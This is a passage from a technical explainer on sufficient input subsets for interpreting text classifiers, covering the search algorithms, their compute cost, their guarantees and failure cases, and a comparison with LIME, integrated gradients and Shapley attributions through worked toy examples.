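*Today*, *not* and *bad* tied in the first step of the example. The order of masking made no difference there, since masking the rightmost of them first leads to the same two subsets. But the order matters when a text repeats a word. If a review contains *great* twice and either one is enough, a rule that breaks ties by masking the leftmost word first will always return the second *great*. Over thousands of reviews, this would make the classifier seem to rely more on the ends of texts.

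Something similar has happened with images. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept the last 5% of pixels from the sweep for each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For one network, these pixels gathered along the bottom edge. The team suspected ties, so they added random noise to the scores on 1,000 images, with a variance of 10⁻¹², too small to affect anything except ties and near-ties. The pixels kept after this change were mostly towards the centre.

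Ties are common when a classifier is very confident, because probabilities such as 0.99999998 and 0.99999999 can round to the same number. With two classes, computing the log-odds ln(f/(1 − f)) directly from the network's raw outputs avoids most of this rounding. The log-odds rise whenever f rises, so they separate values that rounding had tied but otherwise keep the same order. The threshold τ becomes ln(τ/(1 − τ)). Exact ties, such as the one between *not* and *bad*, remain. It is better to break these ties at random when counting where in a text the sufficient words occur.

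### What the search costs

The first sweep over a text of p words needs p(p + 1)/2 scores, which is 11,325 for 150 words and 125,250 for 500. Each further subset needs another sweep over the remaining words. If the first SIS in a 150-word review has six words, the second sweep covers 144 words and needs 10,440 scores, for a total of 21,765.

The work grows faster than the number of scores, because each masked text is as long as the original. For a 500-word text, the classifier processes 125,250 × 500 words, or about 63 million. For a 150-word text, it processes about 1.7 million. A text 3.3 times as long therefore takes about 37 times as much work.

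The trial copies within a step don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can score many of them in one batch. The steps must run in order, because each starts from the text that the last one left. If a whole step fits in one batch, the first sweep takes 150 batches for a 150-word text and 500 for a 500-word text. If a batch can hold at most 128 copies, the sweep takes 172 and 1,232 batches, respectively.

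Carter and colleagues say the number of classifier evaluations needed to find k subsets is proportional to p²k without batching and pk with it, counting a whole batch as one evaluation. Batching makes the search finish sooner, but the classifier still processes every copy, and a company that charges by the word will charge for all 63 million words.

Carter and colleagues report that finding each SIS in a CIFAR-10 photograph took 30 to 60 seconds with small image networks. Each photograph has 1,024 pixels, so one sweep needs 524,800 scores. In 2025, Bassan and colleagues ran the search on BERT and reported an average of 14.9 seconds for a film review and 23.1 seconds for a pair of sentences from SNLI, with no run reaching their ten-minute limit.

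The BERT times are hard to extrapolate. A pair of short sentences should need far fewer scores than a film review, so the two runs probably differed in more than text length. When the mask token replaced the other words, only 49% of the SNLI subsets kept the original label, compared with 98% for the reviews. With the same mask and a threshold above 0.5, every subset would have kept it, so the SNLI search may have used a different mask from the test, or a threshold of 0.5 or below. The paper's own network, which marks a subset while making its prediction, needed about a thousandth of a second.

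### Batched Gradient SIS

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and each 299 × 299 image has 89,401 pixels. A full sweep of one image would take about four billion scores. Carter and colleagues wrote Batched Gradient SIS for such inputs. It modifies BackSelect by estimating the effect of masking each pixel instead of measuring it, and by masking k pixels per step instead of one.

The estimate comes from treating the mask as adjustable. In a text, give each word a number M_i that is 0 when the word is present and 1 when it is fully masked. In between, the classifier receives a blend of the word's embedding e_i and the mask's embedding z:

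(1 − M_i) e_i + M_i z.

The derivative of the score with respect to M_i predicts what will happen to the score as the word fades out. For a word that is still present, it equals

∂f/∂M_i = (z − e_i) · ∇_i f,

where ∇_i f is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at position i. A strongly negative value means that the classifier seems to need the word. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every word at once, so a single gradient calculation replaces all the trial copies in a step. The routine masks the k words with the highest values and then calculates the gradient again.

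A sweep takes about p/k gradient calculations. With k = 100, an ImageNet photograph needs 895 gradient calculations instead of four billion scores, and Carter and colleagues found one SIS for each of 32 photographs in one to two minutes. A 500-word text would take 500 gradient calculations with k = 1 and 100 with k = 5. Each gradient calculation takes more computation than a plain score because the network has to run backwards as well as forwards.

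FindSIS works as before, except that it restores k words at a time and checks the real score after each group. The result is therefore always sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary, as the toy text shows. At the start, part one is the larger, so only its words affect the score. If each part of the score changes linearly as one word fades out, the derivatives are −0.70 for *lovely*, −0.40 for *smell* and 0 for the other three.

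With k = 2 and ties going to the leftmost word, the first step masks *today* and *not*. The second masks *bad*, which still has a derivative of 0, and *smell*, to fill the group of two. The third masks *lovely*. The routine then restores the groups in reverse order. *Lovely* alone scores 0.50, and the next group restores both *smell* and *bad*. The routine returns {*lovely*, *smell*, *bad*}, which scores 0.90 but includes an unnecessary word.

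The extra word also keeps the search from finding the second subset, *not bad*. Only *today* and *not* remain, and they score 0.15, so the search stops. One remedy is to run the exact search on the three returned words before looking for another subset. This requires computing six scores, reduces the subset to {*lovely*, *smell*} and puts *bad* back among the remaining words.

The derivatives were poor estimates. Masking *lovely* in the full text lowers the score by 0.10, not the 0.70 estimated from its derivative, because the score depends on *not bad* instead once part one has fallen far enough. A derivative describes only the start of the fade, when part one is still the larger. The order was still right in this case, but it may not be in others. When Carter and colleagues ran the gradient version on CIFAR-10 with k = 1, it favoured pixels near the edges of the images, unlike the original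 search. Both sets of pixels reached the threshold of 0.99, so both were sufficient, but a claim about which parts of an image the network relies on would have depended on which search was used.

The method also needs access to the model's gradients, so it doesn't work through an interface that returns only scores. One can still mask several words per step using measured scores. With k = 5, a 500-word text then needs 25,250 scores, about a fifth of the original number. But words that can stand in for each other may all look unnecessary. If either of two uses of *great* is enough, masking just one doesn't lower the score, so a single step may mask both.

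No published study seems to have tested Batched Gradient SIS on text. A large k is probably unsuitable for text, because an SIS in a 150-word beer review typically has about six words, and removing five at a time would be far too coarse. Using large steps only at the beginning may be better. For a 500-word text, 90 gradient steps that each remove five words leave 50 words, and the exact search then needs 1,275 scores to finish.

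### Starting with whole sentences

Searching for sufficient sentences first and then for words inside them requires even fewer scores, though it misses short subsets spread over several sentences. Suppose a 500-word text has 25 sentences of 20 words each. The sweep over sentences takes 325 scores. If two sentences are sufficient, the sweep over their 40 words takes another 820, for a total of 1,145, about 1% of the number needed for the full search.

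For a full SIS-collection, words from the chosen sentences that aren't in the SIS should go back into the pool before the next round. Otherwise the search discards evidence without testing it, and the check on the leftover words no longer covers the whole text.

### Ordering the words only once

Ranking the words only once takes less computation. The simplest way is to mask each word of the full text on its own and rank the words by how far the score falls. FindSIS then adds words, starting with the one that caused the largest fall, until the score reaches τ. Any attribution method can supply the ranking instead.

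Carter and colleagues compared several such orders on the beer reviews with positive aroma predictions. One came from integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. All the resulting subsets are sufficient, so the comparison is between their lengths.

| Source of the order | Median length, % of text | Longest, % of text |
|---|---|---|
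| BackSelect | 3.9 | 17.3 |
| Masking each word once | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| LIME | 7.2 | 84.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7 | 89.7 |

Masking each word once works surprisingly well. For a 150-word review, it takes 150 scores to set the order and about eight more to build the subset, compared with 11,325 for BackSelect. The median subset is about 30% longer than BackSelect's, or roughly two extra words in such a review. This makes it a good choice when there are thousands of texts to process and a slightly longer subset does no harm. The other two orders are riskier because, in the worst cases, their subsets had to include most of the review to reach the threshold.

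A fixed order works worst on texts that repeat their evidence. If *not bad* scored 0.90 in the example, like *lovely smell*, masking any single word would leave the score at 0.90. All five words would tie, and their order would depend only on how the program broke the tie. A random order might begin *smell*, *not*, *lovely*, and FindSIS would return all three. BackSelect starts from the same tie, but after it masks one or two words, rescoring the text with each remaining word masked shows which ones have become necessary.

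ShortKit-ML's *SIS (Sufficient Input Subsets)* documents a more extreme version in current software. The tool looks for sufficient dimensions of an embedding instead of sufficient words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, and each number is one dimension. The tool trains a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to predict the labels from the embeddings. It then goes through the dimensions from the smallest coefficient to the largest, ignoring signs, sets each one to zero, and leaves it at zero only if the prediction stays the same. If a small share of the dimensions is enough on average (15% or less by default), the tool flags a possible shortcut, meaning the model may rely on a few features that only happen to go with the right label.

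Using the same removal order for every input is fast but crude. Carter and colleagues show that for a model of this kind, with features centred on zero, their search picks the features with the largest products of coefficient and value. A dimension with a coefficient of 3 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.3, while one with a coefficient of 1 and a value of 2 contributes 2. ShortKit-ML tries to remove the second dimension before the first, although the second matters far more for this input.

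The rule of masking something and restoring it if the decision changes also works on words. It needs only one score per word, so the example text takes five scores instead of 15. With τ = 0.7, going from left to right removes *lovely*, *smell* and *today* and keeps *not* and *bad*. Going from right to left keeps *lovely* and *smell* instead, so the result depends on the direction.

### Delta debugging

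Programmers have a related problem when a long file crashes a program and they want to find the shortest part of the file that still crashes it. Delta debugging is a standard way to do this. The same method works on a text if the test is whether the remaining words still score at least τ, instead of whether the remaining part of the file still causes the crash.

The method tries large pieces first. It cuts the text into two halves and scores each one with the other masked. If one half is sufficient, it discards the other and repeats the search on the half it kept. If neither is sufficient, it cuts the text into smaller pieces and tests each piece alone, then tests the text with each piece removed in turn. It stops when the pieces are single words and removing any one of them would bring the score below τ.

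On the toy text, the first half is *lovely smell*, which scores 0.90, so the method removes the other three words at once. *Lovely* scores 0.50 alone and *smell* 0.20, so it keeps both, having computed three scores in total. The method is most efficient when the sufficient words are close together, as they are here. When they are far apart, most attempts to remove many words at once fail, and in the worst case the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, as it does for BackSelect.

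Delta debugging uses each score only to check whether it reaches τ, so it keeps the first half it finds sufficient, even if the other half contains a shorter sufficient subset. Because it needs only a yes or no, it is a natural choice when an interface returns only a label. No published study seems to have compared it with BackSelect on text classifiers.

### Available code

The Gifford Lab at MIT published the code for its 2019 experiments, including the trained beer-review networks, but wrote it mainly for development. The lab directs other users to a version in Google's google-research repository, which has a tutorial and needs only Python and the numerical library NumPy. Carter and colleagues used Google's version for CIFAR-10 and released separate code for Batched Gradient SIS. The module in seqgra has functions for finding a single SIS or a whole collection. ShortKit-ML is available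 from the Python package index under an MIT licence, but it works on embedding dimensions, so it can't replace a search over words. None of these packages seems to have a published test on a current language model.

In seqgra, the user supplies a function that takes a batch of inputs and returns a score for each. Instead of embeddings, the user can pass a row of ones, with one number per word, and a row of zeros as the fully masked version. The function then turns each row it receives into a masked text and sends that text to the model. This works for a language model accessed through an online interface, and each number can just as easily stand for a sentence as for a word.

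The toy text can quickly test any installation. With τ = 0.7 and positions numbered from 0, seqgra should return positions 0 and 1 as the first subset and 3 and 4 as the second. The first sweep should mask positions 2, 3, 4, 1 and 0, in that order, with scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. The second sweep should mask positions 2, 4 and 3, in that order, with scores of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.10. If the first sweep begins with position 4, the program is breaking ties from the right.

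## What the search guarantees and what it can miss

BackSelect tests only a tiny share of the possible subsets, so it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient one. Carter and colleagues state two weaker guarantees, Propositions 1 and 2. Both follow from the order of the search and hold for any classifier if the fully masked text scores below τ.

### The two propositions

Proposition 1 is about each returned subset S_k. Masking any one of its words brings its score below τ:

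f(x_{S_k∖{i}}) < τ for every word i in S_k.

The proposition adds that S_k is the smallest sufficient subset among all those that the sweep tested.

To see why, let A_m be the set of words still unmasked when BackSelect has m left. FindSIS starts from the empty text, goes up through A_1, A_2 and so on, and returns the first set that reaches τ. If that set is A_m, then A_{m−1} scored below τ. BackSelect reached A_{m−1} by masking the word of A_m whose loss left the highest score, so masking any other word of A_m would also have left a score below τ. Likewise, every smaller set that BackSelect tried scored no higher than the set it kept at that size, which was also below τ.

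An SIS therefore never contains a word that the classifier doesn't use, because masking such a word would leave the score unchanged. This guarantee requires a measured score for every candidate at every step. Batched Gradient SIS uses derivatives instead, so it loses the guarantee, which is why its result in the last section included the unnecessary word *bad*. If the words are ranked only once, FindSIS guarantees only that the last word it added is needed.

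Masking every word in the collection while keeping all the others brings the score below τ (Proposition 2). This holds because SIScollection stops only when the remaining words score below τ, and it must eventually stop because each round removes at least one word.

The search can miss some sufficient subsets. Carter and colleagues describe the collection as complete, in the sense that no additional SIS exists outside it, which is too strong if it covers every sufficient subset. Suppose τ = 0.7 and a review reads *amazing fresh stale*. *Amazing* scores 0.90 alone and at least 0.85 with any of the other words, *fresh* scores 0.75 alone, *stale* scores 0.20, and *fresh stale* scores 0.50. The search removes *amazing* and stops because the leftover words score 0.50, below τ. It misses *fresh*, which is sufficient by itself, because *stale* lowered the score. One extra sweep over the leftover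 words, despite their low score, would find it.

### Classifiers that suit the search

For some simple kinds of classifier, the search does better than the propositions require. One kind computes

f(x) = g(b + c_1 + c_2 + … + c_p),

where c_i is the amount that word i adds compared with a mask, b is the total for a fully masked text, and g is a function that always rises. Logistic regression on word counts has this form. Masking a word just removes its c_i from the sum, so BackSelect masks the words in order from the lowest c_i to the highest, and FindSIS returns the few with the highest. No other set of the same size scores higher, so the first SIS is a smallest sufficient subset. Carter and colleagues state that the whole collection then meets all three criteria from the first section.

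Even here, the search can find fewer non-overlapping sufficient subsets than the text contains. Let g be the logistic function, b = −1 and τ = 0.7, and suppose that *superb*, *lovely*, *crisp* and *fresh* add 1.6, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The first SIS is {*superb*, *lovely*}, with a score of 0.89. The leftover words, *crisp fresh*, score 0.48, which is below τ, so the collection has only one subset. Yet {*superb*, *fresh*} and {*lovely*, *crisp*} have no word in common and score 0.73 each, so both are sufficient. The search finds only one subset because it puts both strong words in it.

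The search also works well for the logical OR from the first section, where the score is the highest of several group scores. Carter and colleagues assume that each group reaches τ, that no two groups score the same, and that a group falls below τ if it loses any one word. As long as the highest-scoring group is intact, masking a word outside it doesn't change the score. BackSelect therefore masks all the other words first, and the search returns the groups from the highest score to the lowest, regardless of length. For example, a nine-word group that scores 0.85 comes before a single word that scores 0.75.

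For a logical AND, the single SIS that combines all the groups is also the smallest sufficient subset, because every group must be intact for the classifier's score to reach τ.

The paper's conditions need a small addition, because they rule out a group that still reaches τ after losing one word, but not one that falls below τ after losing one word and reaches it again after losing two. The OR and AND results hold if no smaller part of a group reaches τ.

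The paper's last example is a function that measures how close an input is to a stored pattern, with τ set to the input's own score. Carter and colleagues say the search returns every feature that is closer to its target value than the mask is. This is true when no feature is further from its target than the mask. If some are, masking them raises the score above τ, and the search may then be able to drop some of the closer features too.

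Neural networks for text rarely fit any of these forms. If a function is submodular, meaning that a word adds less when more words are already present, mathematicians can often prove a limit on how far a step-by-step search falls short of the best answer. Carter and colleagues consider such assumptions inappropriate for functions learned from data. The score in the last section's toy text is not submodular, because *bad* lowers it from 0.10 to 0.05 on its own but raises it from 0.15 to 0.80 when *not* is present.

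### Two texts with a smaller subset than the search returns first

The next table gives invented scores for two three-word texts, again with τ = 0.7. The letters a, b and c stand for *pumpkin*, *pie* and *nice* in text A, and for *good*, *not* and *bad* in text B.

| Words kept | Text A: *pumpkin pie nice* | Text B: *good not bad* |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| a, b | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| a, c | 0.80 | 0.50 |
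| b, c | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| a | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| c | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| none | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In text A, BackSelect masks *nice* first because *pumpkin pie* has the highest score of the three pairs. Neither *pumpkin* nor *pie* is sufficient alone, so the first SIS is {*pumpkin*, *pie*}. *Nice* still scores 0.75, so the search returns it as the second SIS. Both are subset-minimal, but the first is twice as long as the smallest. To find the shortest rationale, it is therefore better to run the whole collection and compare lengths, although the search may never return a shorter subset that shares a word with the first one.

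The search does worse on text B. Masking *good* leaves a score of 0.60 and masking either of the other words leaves 0.50, so BackSelect masks *good* first. It then masks *not* and finally *bad*. When the search adds the words back in reverse order, *bad* scores 0.30, *not bad* scores 0.60, and only the full text reaches τ. The search therefore returns all three words, although *good* alone is sufficient. It never scores *good* by itself, and no words are left for a second round.

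The result for text B is consistent with Proposition 1, because masking any single word brings the score below τ. But it fails the second criterion for a collection, because *good* is sufficient on its own. So a subset from which no single word can be removed is not necessarily minimal.

The two properties are the same if the classifier is monotone, meaning that unmasking a word never lowers the score. Suppose a returned subset S had a smaller sufficient part. Masking one word of S outside that part would leave a set that still contains the part. If the classifier is monotone, that set would score at least τ, which Proposition 1 rules out. The classifier is monotone on text A, so the only problem there is length. It is not monotone on text B, where unmasking *not* next to *good* lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.50.

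Text classifiers are generally not monotone, because some words lower the score. This is harmless if the search leaves those words out of the subset it returns, as it does in the weighted-sum case. The problem in text B comes from words that lower the score in one combination and raise it in another.

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, describe the same gap for a related kind of explanation, in which a set of features is enough if at least a share T of the inputs with the same values for those features get the same class. They call a set *locally minimal* if it is enough but would stop being enough if any single feature were removed. In their example, a decision tree has three features and T is 0.7. Removing feature 3 first leaves {1, 2}, which has a share of 0.75, and neither of those features can then be removed. But feature 3 alone is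 also enough, with a share of exactly 0.7. A search that followed BackSelect's rule and kept the highest share at each step would remove feature 2, then feature 1, and find {3}.

Izza and colleagues cite earlier experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of the sets found this way were also subset-minimal. The rate could be quite different for neural networks that classify text, because decision trees are much simpler functions.

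Checking whether a short SIS is subset-minimal takes little compute. A six-word subset has 62 smaller non-empty parts, and the sweep has already scored 20 of them, which leaves 42 to score. For text B, only *good* is left. The work doubles with every extra word, so a 25-word subset would need more than 33 million scores.

### When the score recovers

The guarantee about single removals doesn't require a full sweep. BackSelect could stop as soon as masking any remaining word would bring the score below τ, and the words left would pass the test. But a full sweep can find a smaller subset if the score later recovers, as it did with the handwritten 9 from the last section. The network gave that smaller subset a probability of 0.704, compared with 0.700 for the larger one.

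The full sweep never returns a larger subset than the early stop, because both mask the same words until the prediction first falls below the threshold. The difference was probably small for the beer reviews, because the rating fell steadily as the search masked the last important words.

Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) use a search that stops early in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*. They delete steps from the written reasoning of language models, including GPT-5, instead of masking words in a text. The search deletes a step only if the model still gives the same answer, and ends when deleting any one of the remaining steps would change the answer. Like Carter and colleagues, they guarantee that the result passes the single-removal test and warn that a smaller set may exist.

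On average, this search removed 46% of the steps, and the model kept its original answer in 86% of cases. If every deletion preserved the answer, the 86% should be 100%, so the final evaluation presumably differed from the checks made during the search. The guarantees for an SIS are limited in the same way, because they cover only the scores used in the search. If a language model's scores vary between runs, a subset that just reached τ during the search may fall below it the next time.

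### Words that work together

The search runs backwards mainly because some words matter only in combination. Suppose a text contains *not*, *bad* and 20 words that have no effect, and that *not bad* scores 0.80, a fully masked text scores 0.10, and *not* or *bad* alone scores 0.05. A forward search would add all 20 neutral words first, because each leaves the score at 0.10, while adding *not* or *bad* would lower it to 0.05. It would therefore return the entire text. BackSelect starts with both *not* and *bad* present, so masking either one lowers the score, while masking a neutral word doesn't. It masks the 20 neutral words and returns {*not*, *bad*}.

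Forward search is better in other cases. It begins by scoring each word alone, so it would find *nice* in text A and *good* in text B immediately. It also requires fairly little computation when the subset is short. Finding six words in a 150-word review takes 885 scores, about 8% as many as a full backward sweep. It makes sense to run both searches and keep the shorter result. A forward result can contain unnecessary words, so it should go through BackSelect before the comparison.

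### Subsets that share a word

Because the subsets in a collection can't share words, the search leaves out alternatives that overlap. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an invented classifier that scores only the taste of a beer. The classifier finds a word about taste and scores the review by the strongest opinion attached to that word. It gives "Tastes good, refreshing" a 0.6, because *good* and *refreshing* each score 0.6.

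With τ = 0.6, both {*Tastes*, *good*} and {*Tastes*, *refreshing*} are sufficient. Once the search returns one of them, it can't use *Tastes* again, and the remaining opinion word scores 0 because it isn't attached to anything. The collection therefore has only one subset, and a reader might conclude that the other opinion word didn't contribute to the prediction.

One can look for overlapping alternatives by masking the words of the SIS one at a time and rerunning the search on the rest of the text each time. If the search returned {*Tastes*, *refreshing*}, masking *refreshing* leads to {*Tastes*, *good*}. With *Tastes* masked, the search finds no SIS, which suggests that the decision depends on that word whichever opinion goes with it. For a six-word SIS in a 150-word review, this takes six more sweeps of 149 words, or 67,050 scores.

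A collection may include only some of the sufficient subsets, since listing all the overlapping ones is rarely practical. If a classifier needs any three of ten words, there are 120 smallest sufficient subsets, but a collection can contain at most three of them because its subsets share no words.

### How ties choose between subsets

In "Tastes good, refreshing", the subset the search returns depends on how the program breaks ties. Masking either *good* or *refreshing* leaves the score at 0.6. If the program masks the leftmost word in a tie, it removes *good* and returns {*Tastes*, *refreshing*}, but if it masks the rightmost, it returns {*Tastes*, *good*}.

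Across many inputs, such choices can create a false pattern. This probably happened with the pixels that Carter and colleagues found along the bottom edge of CIFAR-10 photographs.

Both propositions hold under any tie-breaking rule because their proofs depend only on the scores. But a poor rule can mislead anyone who uses the subsets to judge which of several words most affects the classifier's prediction.

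### Checking a result in practice

The easiest check is to repeat the search several times with random tie-breaking. In the beer example, *Tastes* would appear in every run, and *good* and *refreshing* would each appear in about half. Words that appear in every run are safer to report as important than words that appear only in some, though agreement between runs doesn't prove that the subset is the smallest. In Text B, two pairs tie, but the third pair scores higher, so the search always masks *good* first and every run returns the same three words.

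Beam search addresses this problem by keeping the best w subsets at each size, rather than only the best one, and trying to mask each of their words. With w = 2, it finds the smallest subset in both texts of the table. In text A, it keeps *pumpkin nice* as well as *pumpkin pie*, so it then tests *nice*. In text B, it keeps *not bad* and one of the two pairs that contain *good*, so it then tests *good*. Beam search takes roughly w times as much computation as BackSelect. It can occasionally drop the path that BackSelect would have followed, so it is worth running both and keeping the shorter subset.

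Only an exhaustive search can show that a subset is the smallest. The sensible order is to score all single words, then all pairs, then all triples, and stop at the first size where some subset reaches τ. For a text of p words, the single words and pairs together take

p + p(p − 1)/2 = p(p + 1)/2

scores, which is exactly the cost of one BackSelect sweep. For the price of a second sweep, then, one can find out for certain whether any one or two words of a review are sufficient. Triples are much more expensive, at 551,300 scores for 150 words.

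For a text of 12 words, or a longer one split into 12 sentences, scoring all 4,096 subsets takes less work than one BackSelect sweep over a 150-word review. Running both this exhaustive search and BackSelect on 200 such texts shows how often BackSelect misses the smallest sufficient subset for a particular classifier, mask and threshold. This takes about 820,000 scores, about as many as 72 sweeps over 150-word reviews. BackSelect may miss the smallest subset more often on longer texts, which have more possible subsets.

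## How a sufficient subset differs from word attribution scores

An SIS separates the words that are enough for a decision from the rest of the text. Attribution methods instead give every word a number, which can show that one word contributed twice as much as another, or that a word counted against the decision. The highest-scoring words may not form a sufficient subset, even for a classifier with only four relevant words.

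### Four attribution methods

*Leave-one-out*, or occlusion, masks one word, keeps the others and records how far the score falls:

a_i = f(x) − f(x_{[p]∖{i}})

Computing leave-one-out scores for a text of p words requires p copies of the text, each with one word masked. BackSelect scores the same copies in its first step, so the SIS search also produces the leave-one-out scores.

*LIME* hides many random groups of words and gets the classifier's score for each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those scores,

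g = w_0 + w_1 m_1 + … + w_p m_p,

where m_i is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 if it doesn't. Copies closer to the original text count for more in the fit. The weight w_i is the attribution of word i. Camburu (2020), in the doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, points out that this sum may not reproduce the score of the very text it is meant to explain.

*Integrated gradients* starts from a fully masked text, moves all the embeddings towards their real values together, and adds up the gradients on the way:

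a_i = (e_i − z) · ∫₀¹ ∇_i f(z + t(e − z)) dt

Here e_i is the embedding of word i, z is the mask's embedding, and t runs from 0 (fully masked) to 1 (the real text). The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x_∅). The method needs access to the model's gradients.

*Shapley values* come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. For a text, the members are the words and the earnings are the score:

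φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ [p]∖{i}} ( |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ) · ( f(x_{S∪{i}}) − f(x_S) )

If we unmask the words of a fully masked text one at a time, the score may change when word i appears. The Shapley value of word i is the average of this change over all p! orders in which the words can be unmasked. The fraction in the formula is the share of these orders in which exactly the words of S come before word i.

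*Shapley in Context* (2026) gives the example sentence "The company reported strong earnings". The neutral version leaves out *strong* and replaces *earnings* with *financial statement*. The Shapley value of *strong* is the average of the effect of adding it before *financial statement* and the effect of adding it before *earnings*.

Shapley values add up to f(x) − f(x_∅), a word that never changes the score gets zero, and two words that contribute equally to every subset get equal values. Camburu recounts a 2017 proof by Lundberg and Lee that no other additive attribution meets three conditions: the scores add up exactly, absent words get zero, and a word that contributes at least as much to every subset in one model as in another gets at least as high a value in the first model.

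Exact Shapley values are slow to compute because the formula covers all 2^p subsets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that computing them is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, people use approximations such as SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes even SHAP as computationally demanding on long texts. The simplest approximation averages over a sample of random orders, each of which takes p scores. For a 150-word review, 75 orders take about as many scores as one BackSelect sweep.

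All four methods compare the text with altered versions of it, so choosing a mask is a problem for all of them. According to the survey, the rule for scoring a text with missing features substantially affects Shapley values.

### The same text under each method

The example classifier for *lovely smell today not bad* takes the larger of two parts. *Lovely smell* scores 0.90 and *not bad* scores 0.80, and with τ = 0.7 the search returns both pairs. The four methods give these attributions:

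| Method | *lovely* | *smell* | *today* | *not* | *bad* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, with all copies weighted equally | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Leave-one-out scores *not* and *bad* as low as *today*, because masking either one has no effect while *lovely smell* is in place. Yet *not* and *bad* together are enough for the decision without any other words.

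Integrated gradients also gives *not* and *bad* zero. If each part's score changes linearly as any one word fades in, as in the earlier gradient example, *lovely smell* scores higher than *not bad* all the way from the masked text to the real one, so *not* and *bad* never affect the result. Halfway, for example, *lovely smell* scores 0.425 and *not bad* 0.275.

Shapley values do credit *not* and *bad*, because some orders unmask them before *lovely smell* is complete. Since *today* has no effect, the calculation needs only the other four words. *Not* adds 0.05 to an empty text, 0.70 when only *bad* is there, 0.30 when *lovely* and *bad* are there, and 0.60 when *smell* and *bad* are there. In all other cases it adds nothing. Its value is therefore

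φ_not = 0.05/4 + (0.70 + 0.30 + 0.60)/12 ≈ 0.15.

The LIME weights look similar, but the fitted sum gives the full text a score of 1.03, while the classifier gives it 0.90.

None of the rows shows that the words work in pairs. Suppose a second classifier starts at 0.10 and adds 0.36 for *lovely*, 0.16 for *smell*, 0.15 for *not* and 0.13 for *bad*. It gives the full text the same score and has the same Shapley values as the first, so those values alone can't distinguish the two classifiers. But in the second, *lovely smell* scores only 0.62 and *not bad* only 0.38, so neither pair is sufficient. The search returns one subset, {*lovely*, *smell*, *not*}, which scores 0.77.

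Shapley interaction values extend the method to measure the joint contribution of two features. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) uses them. A common version averages how much more a pair adds together than its two words add separately. On the example text, this gives 0.24 for *lovely* with *smell* and 0.37 for *not* with *bad*. The values for pairs with one word from each group are all negative, from −0.11 to −0.28, because each group makes the other less useful. These values show which words work together, but a 150-word review has 11,175 pairs to estimate and read.

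The SIS-collection also has a gap, because it doesn't show that *lovely* contributes more than *smell*. Carter and colleagues partly fill this gap by shading the words of an SIS by order of removal, with the last words removed shown darkest. The shading ranks the words within the subset but doesn't show how much each one contributes.

### Why both explanations can be right

Camburu and colleagues argue that these differences aren't errors, because a prediction can have more than one correct explanation in terms of words, and Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets are designed to find different ones.

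Their first example is a rule-based classifier for film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the text contains *very good*, otherwise 0.7 if it contains *nice*, otherwise 0.6 if it contains *good*, and otherwise 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7. One can say that only *nice* matters, because its rule produced the score, or that *good* matters too, because it would raise the score from 0 to 0.6 if *nice* were absent.

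The sufficient subset is {*nice*}. The Shapley values are 0.4 for *nice* and 0.3 for *good*. *Nice* raises the score by 0.7 if it is added before *good* and by 0.1 if it is added after, which averages 0.4. *Good* raises it by 0.6 if added first and by nothing if added second, which averages 0.3. A reader can't tell from the Shapley values alone whether the classifier needs both words or only one.

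The two methods disagree more on "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which scores 0.9. The sufficient subset is {*very*, *good*}, but the Shapley values are 0.42 for *good*, 0.37 for *nice* and only 0.12 for *very*. *Nice* played no part in producing the 0.9, but it ranks above *very* because it can produce a score of 0.7 alone, while *very* has no effect without *good*.

Camburu calls Shapley scores a *neighbourhood* explanation because they average a word's contribution over many altered versions of the text. A sufficient subset is a *pointwise* explanation, which covers only what the classifier used on this text. The term "pointwise" fits SIS less well, because the subset SIS finds also depends on how the classifier scores altered versions of the text.

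Camburu and colleagues also define a sufficient subset more strictly than SIS does. Their subset must keep the original score, or almost, while an SIS only has to reach τ. For the first review, the search returns {*nice*} at τ = 0.7, as they say. At τ = 0.6, it returns {*nice*} and then {*good*}, so either word is enough for a score of 0.6. For the second review, a threshold of 0.9 gives {*very*, *good*}, and a threshold of 0.7 adds {*nice*} as a second subset. At 0.6 the subsets are {*good*} and {*nice*}, neither of which contains *very*. Some of the information that Camburu and colleagues find only in Shapley values is therefore available from SIS at a lower threshold.

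Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Camburu cites the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a neutral value of 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, which determines the result. Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients, considered the choice between the two attributions subjective. For a threshold of 1, the only sufficient subset contains both inputs, because replacing either with 0 lowers the minimum to 0.

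Camburu and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which kind of explanation a method is meant to give. They criticise earlier tests that compared Shapley methods with sufficient-subset methods on how well they found the "true" features. The datasets in those tests happened to have a single answer under both definitions, but readers could easily infer that this is always the case. The objection is convincing, because a test that counts *nice* as wrong in the second film review measures agreement with a definition rather than the quality of a method.

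### Evidence that cancels out

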